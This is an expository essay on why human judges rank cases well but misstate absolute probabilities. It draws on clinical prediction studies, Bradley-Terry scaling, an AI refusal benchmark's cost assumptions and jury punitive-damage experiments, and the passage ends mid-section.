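# Why human overseers can rank AI outputs but misjudge absolute risk

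## Ranking cases and putting numbers on them

Human oversight of AI depends on people judging what AI systems produce and might do. Some of these judgments are comparative, as when a person reads two chatbot answers and picks the better one. Others are absolute, as when an expert estimates the probability that an AI model will help someone build a weapon, or a reviewer grades the severity of an error on a fixed scale. Doctors, jurors, examiners and nuclear engineers made both kinds of judgment long before AI companies did, and in some of these fields researchers could check the answers. They found repeatedly, though not everywhere, that people rank cases in roughly the right order but give them numbers that are far off.

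Statisticians treat discrimination and calibration as separate properties of a set of risk estimates. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate cases where an event happens from cases where it does not, and it depends only on the order of the cases. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the events that a calibrated judge puts at 20% happen. Much of the vocabulary comes from medicine, where hospitals use formulas that turn data such as a patient's age and blood pressure into a percentage risk. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) complain in *Calibration* that researchers check the calibration of such formulas far less often than their discrimination.

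Suppose three cases carry true risks of 1%, 2% and 4%, and a judge estimates them at 10%, 20% and 40%. The judge has the order and even the ratios right, since the third case is four times as risky as the first. But if a rule forbids accepting any risk above 5%, the judge will reject all three cases when all three should pass. Checking the judge's ordering would not reveal this error.

Predicted risks can also be too low. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives an example in which the predicted risks are 7% for one patient and 1% for another, while the observed figures are 70% and 10%. The sevenfold ratio is correct, but a rule that passes patients with a predicted risk below 5% would pass the second patient, whose true risk is 10%.

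Calibration can also exist without discrimination. If cases at 1%, 2% and 4% are equally common, the event happens in about 2.33% of them overall (the base rate). A forecaster who says 2.33% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one case from another. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) points out that only the base-rate forecast combines perfect calibration with no discrimination. This forecast happens to give the right decision on all three cases under the 5% rule, but with a 3% limit it would let the 4% cases through.

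### Measuring order and level

The usual measure of discrimination is the c-statistic, which many papers call AUC or AUROC. Each case that had the event is paired with each case that did not. The c-statistic is the share of those pairs in which the case with the event had the higher stated risk, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 means that every case with the event ranked above every case without it.

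With 1,000 cases at each of the three risk levels, the expected numbers of events are 10, 20 and 40, and the judge's c-statistic is 0.65, the same as for the true risks. Nobody can do better with this information, because some of the 1% cases go wrong and nearly all of the 4% cases don't. A c-statistic well below 1 therefore need not mean that someone has ranked the risks badly. The c-statistic depends only on the order of the estimates, so multiplying every estimate by ten doesn't change it.

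Choosing between formulas on the c-statistic alone can be misleading. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Framingham had a slightly higher c-statistic, 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, doctors who relied on QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while those who relied on Framingham would select 206. Newer methods have the same problem. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, five models for predicting blood clots in the deep veins had c-statistics between 0.81 and 0.84, but two were clearly miscalibrated, one too high and the other too low over parts of the range.

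Calibration is harder to reduce to one number. The coarsest check compares the average stated risk with the overall event rate, which are 23.3% and 2.33% for the judge above. A finer check converts each stated risk p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on them. The slope from this fit, called the calibration slope, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the stated risks are too spread out, too high for the high-risk cases and too low for the low-risk ones, and a slope above 1 means they are not spread out enough. The calibration intercept should be 0, and a negative value means the estimates are generally too high.

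For the judge in the example, the slope is about 0.77. It is below 1 even though the judge gets the ratios of the risks right, because going from 10% to 40% multiplies the odds by more than going from 1% to 4% does. With the slope held at 1, the intercept is about −2.65, which means the judge's odds are about fourteen times too high. Real formulas can also get both the slope and the intercept wrong. One formula for coronary artery disease, which its developers had fitted to 5,677 patients, had a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04 when other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck.

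Even a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 don't guarantee that the stated risks are right along the whole range. Checking this requires plotting stated risks against observed frequencies, for which Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. If the event has a 1% risk, getting 200 events takes about 20,000 cases. This makes stated risks for rare harms very hard to check, however careful the judging is.

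The Brier score measures both properties at once. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973, for weather forecasts, splits it exactly. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives an elementary derivation. Put the N cases into groups that received the same forecast. Group k has n_k cases, a forecast of q_k and an observed event frequency of f_k, and f is the event frequency overall. Then, with the sign turned so that lower is better:

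$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (q_k - f_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - f)^2 \;+\; f(1-f)$$

The first term is miscalibration, the gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the event happened. The second is discrimination, which lowers the score and grows as the groups differ more in how often the event occurs. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate, so no forecaster can change it. In the example, uncertainty is 0.0228.

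| Forecaster | Stated risks | C-statistic | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the true risks | 1%, 2%, 4% | 0.65 | 0 | 0.00016 | 0.0226 |
| The judge | 10%, 20%, 40% | 0.65 | 0.0567 | 0.00016 | 0.0793 |
| The base-rate forecaster | 2.33% for all | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.0228 |

So the judge with the perfect ordering does about three and a half times worse than a forecaster who can't tell the cases apart. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast "useful" only if its discrimination term exceeds its miscalibration term, and the judge's miscalibration term is about 360 times larger than the discrimination term. The comparison is a little unfair because discrimination can't improve the score much when events are this rare. Even someone who knows the true risks scores less than 1% better than a forecaster who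 always predicts the base rate.

The discrimination term is also not quite the same as the c-statistic. A judge who reversed the order and said 40%, 20% and 10% would keep the full discrimination term in the formula above, because the event would still happen at different rates in the three groups. That judge's c-statistic would be 0.35, which is worse than guessing.

Since the judge's only fault is that its numbers are ten times too high, anyone who had the outcomes of enough past cases could divide by ten and get perfect forecasts. This is called recalibration, which means correcting a judge's numbers with a formula fitted to past outcomes, usually without changing their order. But a clumsy correction can destroy the order. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method that sorts an image classifier's probabilities into bins and replaces each one with the frequency observed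 in its bin. On a standard test with 100 classes of image, averaged over seven classifiers, miscalibration fell from 0.039 to 0.003 (in hundredths of a Brier point). But discrimination fell from 0.702 to 0.128, and the share of images classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. A researcher who looked only at calibration would have called this an improvement. A smoothed correction that follows the original order reduced miscalibration only to 0.033, but it did not reduce discrimination and gave the best Brier score of the methods Resin tried.

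### Scores from comparisons

The judge in the example at least supplied numbers for someone to correct. People who only compare cases supply none, and a statistical model has to produce them. The most common choice is the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who proposed it for chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and AI developers now use it to train models on people's choices. The model gives each item i a score s_i, and the probability that i beats j in a comparison is

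$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(s_i - s_j))}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 0.69 gives odds of two to one, or 67%, and a lead of 1.39 gives odds of four to one, or 80%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

The formula depends only on the difference s_i − s_j. Adding 100 to every score changes neither the differences nor the predicted choices, so no number of comparisons can favour one set of scores over the other. Analysts therefore set the zero by convention. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, describe the two usual ways, giving one chosen item a score of 0 or making all the scores sum to 0. They recommend the second because it minimises the total variance of the estimated scores, which is a sensible reason but unrelated to where the true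 zero lies. Similarly, two people could make identical choices across a hundred pairs of drinks even if one enjoys every drink and the other can't stand any of them.

Without a fixed zero, a risk scale built from comparisons can get the absolute level of risk wrong, as the judge does. If a panel picks the riskier of two cases with odds equal to the ratio of their true risks, it will pick a 4% case over a 1% case 80% of the time. It will pick a 40% case over a 10% case just as often. We therefore can't tell from its choices which pair it saw, even though both risks in the first pair are below a 5% limit and both in the second are above it.

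It would be natural to conclude that comparisons at least give the ratios. They do so only for a panel that happens to choose in this convenient way, because the unit of the scale is missing as well. The reason is clearest in a derivation that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Suppose that each item has a true strength λ, that a person perceives this strength with some random error at each viewing, and that the person picks whichever item seems stronger at that moment. With normally distributed errors this gives Thurstone's own model. With errors from the Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) it gives the Bradley-Terry model, in the form

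$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha(\lambda_i - \lambda_j))}$$

where α is larger when the errors are smaller. The fitted score is therefore α times the strength. A gap of 2 between two scores may mean that the items differ a lot and the judges are erratic, or that the items differ slightly and the judges are very consistent. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, makes the point about Thurstone's scale, whose unit is the spread of the judges' perceptions and which analysts set to 1 arbitrarily. Thurstone was blunt about how little such a scale contains, and wrote of a perceived quality: "It is not a number. It is not a quantity".

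Noise in judgements can change the apparent spacing between cases while barely affecting their order. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons of the kind that schools use to grade essays. With a moderate amount of noise in the judgements, they could replace 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses and recover nearly as good a ranking. If the same were done to the panel above, its preference for the 4% case over the 1% case would drop from 80% to 71%, and the odds from 4 to about 2.5. The order would stay the same, but anyone who read the odds as a ratio of risks would now think the 4% case about two and a half times as dangerous as the 1% case. Training the panel to spot the riskier case 95% of the time would raise the apparent ratio to 19, even though the actual risks would be unchanged.

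If judges always pick the riskier of two cases, the best-fitting gap between the cases' Bradley-Terry scores is infinite. Wu and colleagues state that the scores are finite and unique if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other at least once. Perfectly consistent choices therefore give only the order of the items, and the spacing between them comes entirely from inconsistent choices.

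Nothing here makes the scores useless. If the logarithm of the risk rises in a straight line with the score, then

$$\log(\text{risk}_i) = a + b\,s_i$$

and only a and b are unknown. Two anchors (items whose true value is known from outside the judgements) are enough to find them. With scores of 0, 0.69 and 1.39, and accident records that put the lowest item at 1% and the highest at 4%, the middle item comes out at 2%. If the records had said 10% and 40%, it would have come out at 20%. The straight line is itself an assumption, which comparisons can't test and a third anchor could. In any case the level comes from the records, and the comparisons only interpolate.

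### Decisions that need only an order, and decisions that need a number

Many decisions require only a ranking, not an estimate of absolute risk or quality. Someone choosing which of five draft answers to send needs to know only which is best, and adding a constant to all five scores wouldn't change the choice. A team that can review fifty reports a day needs to find the fifty most worrying ones, but it doesn't have to judge how worrying the fiftieth is, because the team's working hours set the cut-off. However, a ranking can't show whether reviewing fifty reports is enough, or whether the best draft is good enough to send.

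*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores AI models on whether they sensibly answer or decline 15,000 test questions, which requires an estimate of how much harm a wrong answer to each question would do. Judges, mostly other language models, looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. A Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into scores. On a sample of 1,500 questions, a ranking from 25 graduate students correlated at 0.71 with the language models' ranking, which is decent evidence that the two groups order the questions similarly.

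The choices did not supply a cost. Lei and colleagues say so themselves: "the absolute unit requires an explicit modeling choice". They gave the median question a cost of 2, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1, and cited research on money gambles in which people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. A model that knows its own chances should then answer an answerable question when

$$p \ge \frac{L - C}{1 + L}$$

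where p is the probability that its answer is correct, L is the cost of a wrong answer, and C is the cost of refusing needlessly, which they also set at 2. For the median question the right-hand side is zero, so the model should answer however unsure it is. Had they given the median question a cost of 4, the model would need to be 40% sure of the same answer, and with a cost of 20 it would need to be 86% sure. Every comparison that the judges made is compatible with all three rules. The ratios between the costs are no firmer, since Lei and colleagues compute them by exponentiating differences in score, and those differences depend on how consistently the judges chose. The rule also needs p to be calibrated, so it takes two absolute numbers to decide whether to answer a single question.

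The decision to release an AI model has the same form. If a company or regulator has adopted a risk threshold (a limit on the probability and size of harm it considers acceptable), someone has to judge whether the new model exceeds it. Experts may agree that the new model is more dangerous than the last one, and they may well be right, but their agreement helps with that judgment only if someone already knows how dangerous the last model was and roughly how much more dangerous the new one is.

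## Doctors' estimates of death and disease

Hospitals are one of the few places where researchers can check both an expert's risk rankings and their probability estimates on the same cases. Doctors and nurses often have to judge how likely a patient is to die, and they learn the outcome within weeks or months. If they write down a probability beforehand, researchers can easily compare their estimates with what happened.

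### Order and numbers on the same patients

In *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients* (2023), Boeck, Pargger and colleagues followed 961 patients on ventilators in five intensive-care units in Austria, France and Switzerland. Near the start of ventilation, a nurse, a junior doctor and a senior doctor each rated the patient's chance of surviving 28 days on a scale from 0 to 100. About a quarter of the patients died. The c-statistic, which measures only how well the estimates rank patients, was 0.74 for the nurses, 0.78 for the junior doctors and 0.75 for the senior doctors. Boeck and colleagues also built formulas from 62 measurements, such as age, kidney function and blood chemistry. The formulas that used all 62 scored lower, at 0.67 to 0.72, on new patients.

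The staff's survival estimates were much less accurate than their ranking of patients. Among patients to whom they gave a 0 to 60% chance of survival, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher, so roughly half of those given a 30% chance lived. Nurses and doctors made the same error, and it was similar across hospitals and age groups. Within that range, adding 20 points to every estimate would remove most of the error and leave the patients in the same order. Underestimating survival could harm patients, because doctors may withhold life support from those they expect to die anyway.

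*Long-term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation* (Gwilym, Pallmann and colleagues, 2024) reports results from PERCEIVE, a study of patients about to lose a leg to poor circulation or diabetes. Surgeons and anaesthetists made 919 predictions of a patient's risk of dying within a year. The c-statistic, which measures how well the predictions ranked patients by risk, was 0.715. On average, the predicted risks were about 1.2 times the actual death rate. The calibration slope was 0.549, where 1 would be correct, which means the doctors spread their estimates far too widely. They overestimated more as the predicted risk rose.

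Gwilym and colleagues compared the doctors with several formulas, including one that other researchers had developed on 21,597 patients in New Zealand. That formula ranked the patients almost exactly as well as the doctors did, with a c-statistic of 0.717. Its slope was 0.927, and its Brier score (where lower is better) was 0.178, against the doctors' 0.200. Of the 496 patients whose fate was known after a year, 28.4% had died. If the death rate was the same across the 919 predictions, predicting 28% for every patient would have scored about 0.203. The doctors' miscalibration therefore cancelled nearly all the value of their ability to tell patients apart.

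Surgeons also predicted whether the patient would need a second operation on the stump. Their Brier score was 0.151, which is worse than the score of about 0.096 they would have got by predicting the overall rate of 10.7% for everyone, again assuming that the rate was the same among the patients they judged. In a smaller study, *Acute internal medicine physicians' clinical intuition based on acute care telephone referral* (2024), physicians' estimates of death within 31 days had the same faults as the estimates of death in PERCEIVE. The c-statistic was 0.73, the estimates were too high on average, and the slope was below 1.

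Miscalibration is harder to measure when deaths are rare. Brabrand, Hallas and Knudsen (2014), in *Nurses and Physicians in a Medical Admission Unit Can Accurately Predict Mortality*, asked staff at a Danish hospital to estimate each new patient's risk of dying before discharge. Only 3.1% of admissions ended in death. The c-statistic, which measures how well estimates rank patients by risk, was 0.761 for physicians and 0.823 for nursing staff, but both groups failed a test that compares expected with actual deaths among patients with similar stated risks. In a breakdown of 519 admissions, the death rate was 1.5% among patients to whom physicians gave a 0 to 4% risk, 3.8% among those given 5 to 9%, and 5.2% among those given 10% or more. Death rates rose with stated risk, but the rate in the top group was only about half the group's 10% minimum. These rates are rough because they are based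 on 13 deaths.

When Brabrand and colleagues split the physicians by experience, only those with less than five years failed the calibration test. This is weak evidence that experience improves calibration, because the more experienced physicians had only five deaths among their patients, and with so few deaths the test can detect only very large errors. The nursing staff made more predictions, so their results are better evidence. Their c-statistic rose from 0.73 among those with less than five years of experience to 0.87 among those with fifteen or more, but the most experienced group still narrowly failed the calibration test. Calibration was almost perfect when a nurse and a physician agreed to within five points, but with a death rate of 3%, two people can agree that closely just by both thinking that a patient is safe.

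### Which way the numbers err

Surgeons usually overestimate the risk of death. Yang, Mullan and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, reviewed 34 studies of surgeons' unaided predictions. For deaths around the time of the operation, c-statistics ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In six studies they could compare the average stated risk with the actual death rate, and in five of those, surgeons put the risk at roughly one and a half to two times its true level. The exception was a study in which twelve surgeons judged 30 written case summaries. For complications in general, the ratio of stated to actual risk ranged from 0.68 to 4.94, with no consistent direction of error.

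The surgeons may have overestimated risk partly because the question was vague. In a study of 5,099 heart patients that Yang and colleagues include, surgeons estimated each patient's risk of death with no time period specified. Their average estimate was 1.64 times the death rate at 30 days, but 0.76 times the rate at one year and 0.29 times the rate at five years. Their ranking of patients was less affected, with a c-statistic that fell from 0.73 at 30 days to 0.61 at one year. Specifying the period doesn't remove the problem, because the doctors in PERCEIVE gave separate estimates for 30 days and one year and still overestimated 30-day deaths by a factor of 1.9.

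Doctors make the opposite mistake with patients who are close to death, overestimating how long they will live. Glare, Virik and colleagues (2003), in *A systematic review of physicians' survival predictions in terminally ill cancer patients*, pooled 1,563 survival predictions. The median prediction was 42 days, and the median survival was 29. Only a quarter of the predictions were right to within a week. Doctors were much better at ranking patients by survival, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between predicted and actual survival (1 would mean identical order). Glare and colleagues conclude that the predictions "have discriminatory ability even if they are miscalibrated". In a later study of 1,833 palliative patients, *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (2022), doctors were right 77% of the time when they expected a patient to die within a week, but they predicted only 37%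 of the deaths that happened within a week.

The spread of doctors' estimates can also be too wide or too narrow. In *Assessing Physicians' Estimates of the Probability of Coronary Artery Disease*, Schulman, Escarce and colleagues (1992) found that physicians overestimated the risk for low-risk patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones, the reverse of the excessive spread in PERCEIVE. They took the true risks from published prevalence figures, not from their 250 patients' outcomes, so errors in those figures may explain some of the discrepancy. Still, it would be a poor rule to correct a doctor's estimate by assuming that doctors are too pessimistic.

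### Surveys with invented patients

The largest errors come from surveys in which doctors read about imaginary patients. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 primary care practitioners in the United States, about half of them doctors still in training. For each of four short case descriptions, they estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the correct probabilities from published research. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, adapted the survey for 414 family physicians in Istanbul.

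| Survey and disease | Evidence, before the test | Median estimate, before | Evidence, after a positive test | Median estimate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 3–9% | 50% |
| US: urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 20% | 0–8.3% | 80% |
| US: poor blood supply to the heart | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2–11% | 70% |
| US: pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% |
| Istanbul: cervical cancer | 0.01% | 5% | 0.14% | 50% |
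| Istanbul: colorectal cancer | 0.06% | 5% | 0.74% | 40% |
| Istanbul: breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 10% | 2.5–8.7% | 50% |
| Istanbul: urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 40% | 0–8.3% | 90% |
| Istanbul: pneumonia | 5% | 20% | 6.2% | 85% |
| Istanbul: COVID-19 | 45–56% | 80% | 95.4% | 99% |

Doctors' median estimates are all too high. The error is small for COVID-19 after a positive test, but for cervical cancer before a test, the median estimate is 500 times the figure supported by the evidence.

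Morgan and colleagues also worked out where the errors came from. They divided each practitioner's odds after the test by the odds before it to measure how much weight that person gave the result. For a positive urine culture, the median practitioner multiplied the odds by 9, which matches the evidence. The error came from the starting estimate, because multiplying the odds by 9 turns a risk of 1% into about 8% but a risk of 20% into about 69%. Practitioners weighed the results of other tests less accurately. After a positive stress test for heart disease, they multiplied the odds by 21 when the evidence supports a factor between 2 and 2.7, and after a negative mammogram the median practitioner did not lower the odds at all.

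Both surveys also asked a question that needed no medical knowledge. If a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, how likely is someone with a positive result to have the disease? Among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. The median answer was 95% in both countries.

These surveys asked practitioners for numerical estimates, not for which patient was most likely to be ill, and four or six cases would be too few to measure a person's ordering well. The medians are close to the right order, though medians can be in order when many individuals' answers aren't. In both countries, apart from a tie between cervical and colorectal cancer, the only disease out of place in the pre-test estimates is urinary tract infection. The US patient in that case had foul-smelling urine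 but no pain or difficulty, and Morgan and colleagues don't count bacteria without symptoms as an infection. A practitioner who did would have given a high number for a reason that has little to do with judging probability.

The practitioners may never use such probabilities and may have made them up for the survey. Morgan and colleagues suspect that many don't think in probabilities at all. The treatments the practitioners said they would give suggest that the errors matter anyway, since 71% would have given antibiotics to the patient with the positive urine culture and 78% would have treated heart disease in the patient with the positive stress test.

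### Correcting the numbers with outcomes

If someone has recorded how past patients fared, the usual way to correct a doctor's numbers is logistic recalibration, which turns the calibration slope and intercept into a formula. For the doctors in PERCEIVE and deaths within a year, it is

$$\text{log-odds of corrected risk} = -0.533 + 0.549 \times \text{log-odds of stated risk}$$

A stated risk of 50% means even odds, whose logarithm is 0, so only the intercept of −0.533 remains. Those log-odds correspond to a risk of 37%. A stated risk of 80% means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.386. Multiplying by 0.549 and subtracting 0.533 gives 0.228, or a risk of 56%.

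The calculation is valid only if the intercept and slope were estimated together. Many analysts instead estimate the intercept with the slope held at 1, which makes the intercept a complete correction by itself. If −0.533 had been estimated that way, a stated 80% would become 70%. But in PERCEIVE, the anaesthetists who routinely used a risk calculator predicted only about 82% of the actual number of deaths, yet their intercept was −0.179. With the slope held at 1, forecasts that are too low on average always produce a positive intercept, so Gwilym and colleagues must have fitted both numbers together.

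The same method gives a very different formula for second operations, where the surgeons' slope was 0.335 and their intercept −1.361.

| Stated risk | Corrected risk of death within a year | Corrected risk of a second operation within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 15% | 11% |
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 50% | 37% | 20% |
| 80% | 56% | 29% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% |

The correction for death lowers the high estimates and raises those below about 23%. The increases are less trustworthy, because the method fits one straight line in log-odds to all the data, and the most noticeable error in the plotted results was overestimation at the high end. Recalibration doesn't change the order of the patients, so it can't help a doctor who has ranked two of them the wrong way round.

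The formula needs a large record of stated probabilities and outcomes. PERCEIVE had 141 deaths, fewer than the 200 that Van Calster and colleagues cite as a minimum for plotting a full calibration curve. Estimating two numbers takes less data than plotting a curve, but several doctors often judged the same patient, so the 919 predictions carry less information than 919 independent predictions would. Estimates of exactly 0% or 100% are a smaller problem, because their log-odds are infinite. Morgan and colleagues had this problem when they calculated odds, and replaced such answers with 0.1% and 99.9%.

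The record must also come from cases like the new ones. The second column of the table would be badly wrong for second operations, even though the surgeons and hospitals are the same. Differences between groups of doctors matter less here. A stated 50% risk of death within a year becomes 34% or 35% for surgeons and 40 to 42% for anaesthetists, with little difference between seniors and trainees.

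Applying a correction to other patients is riskier. In one of the British studies that Glare and colleagues pooled, doctors' median prediction was 56 days and the patients' median survival was 14. In another, doctors predicted 81 days and the patients lived for 120. A hospital that applied the first study's correction to the second study's patients would have cut the predictions by three quarters when they were already too short. Formulas based on medical measurements have this weakness too, and *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* (2026) warns that their calibration may deteriorate outside the population used to build them. Human judges can also react to a correction. Doctors who learn that a computer will turn their 80% into 56% may start writing 95%.

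Combining a doctor's estimate with a formula is another way to make the predicted risk more accurate. Yang and colleagues give an example from PERCEIVE's predictions of death within 30 days. Senior surgeons' average estimate was 1.81 times the death rate, a general surgical risk formula's was 0.55 times, and a version of the formula that includes the surgeon's judgment gave 0.85 times. Combining the two can also improve or worsen how well patients are ranked by risk. Here the combined c-statistic was 0.77, better than the formula's 0.72 but slightly below the senior surgeons' 0.79.

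### How well doctors really rank

The claim that doctors rank patients well needs some qualification. A c-statistic of 0.715 means that when a patient who died is paired with one who survived, the survivor had the higher stated risk in more than a quarter of pairs (counting ties as half). For second operations the figure was 0.627, much closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing than to the 1 of a perfect ranking. Even perfect estimates of risk would score below 1, so it is fairer to compare doctors with the best available formula. The intensive-care staff did at least as well as the formulas, while surgeons did a little worse. In all nine studies of surgical deaths that Yang and colleagues analysed, at least one formula ranked the patients better than the surgeons did, and where formulas did better, their c-statistic was 0.05 higher on average. Overall, doctors seem to rank patients by risk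 of death about as well as a formula does.

These c-statistics may also understate how well each doctor ranks patients, because they pool estimates from doctors who may use the probability scale differently. If one surgeon says 20% where another would say 40%, patients of equal risk end up far apart in the pooled ranking. Each surgeon could rank their own patients very well while the pooled ranking looks mediocre.

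A more serious objection is that doctors' estimates can affect what happens to their patients. If a doctor thinks that a patient has an 80% chance of dying, the team may work harder on that patient, who then survives and makes the estimate look too high. This could explain part of the overestimation in intensive care, although a doctor who knows what care the patient will get should already have allowed for it. But staff may also withdraw treatment from a patient they expect to die, and the death then makes the estimate look right. Boeck and colleagues had no records of withdrawn treatment, and they point out that such withdrawals would have hidden some of the overestimation, so the true error would be larger than 20 points. Withdrawals would also have raised the c-statistics, so the doctors' ranking of patients may be somewhat worse than it looks. Neither effect can explain the survey results,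 because the surveys involved no patient to treat.

Some of the overestimation may be deliberate. Yang and colleagues suggest that surgeons exaggerate risk as a form of "safety netting", and Ataç and colleagues see some merit in overrating a cancer screening test if it means missing fewer cases. That may be sensible for a doctor who decides alone. It becomes a problem when someone else uses the number, because a patient who hears "40%" and adds their own margin of caution has counted caution twice. Caution also can't explain why practitioners answer 95% to an arithmetic problem whose answer is 2%, or why doctors tell dying patients that they have longer than they do. In intensive care, if the danger is giving up on someone too early, a cautious doctor would overestimate survival. The motive doesn't matter much for recalibration as long as doctors exaggerate consistently.

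### Experts with accurate numbers

Some doctors do give accurate numbers. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues, 2005), oncologists seeing 102 new patients with incurable cancer estimated, for each one, how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. The estimates were well calibrated. For instance, the oncologists expected 90% of patients to outlive their worst-case figure, and 10% died sooner. The form of the question may have helped, since it asked for a range across a group of similar patients, whereas the doctors in Glare and colleagues' review had to name one length of time for one person. But Stockler's patients were also healthier, with a median survival of 12 months, and that may be the reason instead.

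The best-known example of well-calibrated experts comes from bridge, a card game in which two partners bid for a contract, which commits them to winning a certain number of tricks, and then try to fulfil it. In *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge* (1987), the psychologist Gideon Keren asked players, before play began, to estimate the probability that the contract would succeed. Expert tournament players were almost perfectly calibrated, while less skilled players were overconfident. So people can learn to estimate probabilities accurately, at least in some fields.

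Probabilities are easier to estimate in bridge than in medicine. Whether a contract is made is an exact event with a deadline, while the heart surgeons estimated a patient's risk of death without specifying a period. Bridge players need to estimate odds to bid well, and they learn the result within minutes. Regular players also see many contracts succeed and many fail, whereas a physician in the Danish admission unit saw about three deaths in every hundred admissions.

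## Jurors who agree on blame but not on dollars

Punitive damages are money that a defendant must pay on top of compensating the victim, as punishment and as a warning to others. In most American states, the jury chooses the amount. Unlike bridge players, jurors never learn whether they chose correctly, because no later event shows what the amount should have been. Nobody can therefore measure their calibration the way researchers measured doctors'. Researchers can instead check whether people who read the same case give the same answer, and whether they agree more when they don't have to answer in dollars.

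### The same cases on three scales

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, found that people largely agree on how badly a company has behaved, but their dollar awards for the same behaviour are erratic. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, describe the same experiment for a legal audience. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas.

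Every respondent read ten short cases in which an injured person had sued a company. In one, a six-year-old swallowed allergy pills from a bottle whose child-proof cap failed far more often than competitors' caps, and the company had ignored a warning from a federal official. In another, a 75-year-old hurt her back while following an exercise video. The instructions to respondents said that the jury had already awarded $200,000 in compensation. The researchers varied the company's size in all ten cases and the injury's severity in four, which made 28 versions.

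One group of respondents rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 ("completely acceptable") to 6 ("absolutely outrageous"). Another group rated how severely to punish the company, also from 0 to 6. The rest wrote down an amount of punitive damages, with no upper limit.

When the researchers averaged the punishment ratings within groups such as men and women, or richer and poorer people, the averages of any two groups typically correlated at 0.99. Women wanted slightly more punishment than men, by 0.37 points, but ranked the cases in nearly the same order. The 0.99 correlation overstates how much individuals agree. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, points out that two individuals' rankings correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. Demographic groups are close to random samples for this purpose, so their averages would nearly coincide even if individuals disagreed.

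A more useful measure is how well one jury predicts another. The researchers built "synthetic juries" by drawing 12 responses at random for each of the 28 versions and treating the median as that jury's verdict. This gave 28 verdicts from 28 different juries, much as a court system would. They repeated this 60 times for each scale and correlated every set of verdicts with every other set. They also compared each set with the public's typical award, the median of all the dollar amounts respondents gave for each version.

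| Scale | Agreement between 12-person juries | Agreement between 30-person juries | 12-person juries' correlation with the public's typical award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Punishment | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that twelve people's ratings of how severely to punish predict how the public's typical dollar award varies from case to case better than their own dollar amounts do. Dollar awards vary widely between juries. When the allergy pills came from a large company, the median jury awarded $2 million, but the 95% range ran from $500,000 to $15 million.

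### Scaling without a modulus

Kahneman and his colleagues took their explanation from research on the senses. The psychologist S. S. Stevens developed a method called magnitude estimation, in which people assign numbers to sounds or lights in proportion to their loudness or brightness. Experimenters usually present a standard sound first and give everyone a number for it, such as 5, called the modulus. Without a modulus, people choose their own. As Sunstein and colleagues explain, one listener may give 200 to a sound that another gives 10. If the first then gives 500 to a new sound, the second will probably give it 25. They agree that the new sound is two and a half times as loud and disagree only about the unit.

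Punitive damages have the same structure. Zero has a clear meaning, the scale has no top, and nobody tells jurors what any amount in between stands for. If jurors behave like Stevens's listeners, juror j's award follows a power law:

$$\text{award}_j = k_j \times (\text{severity})^b$$

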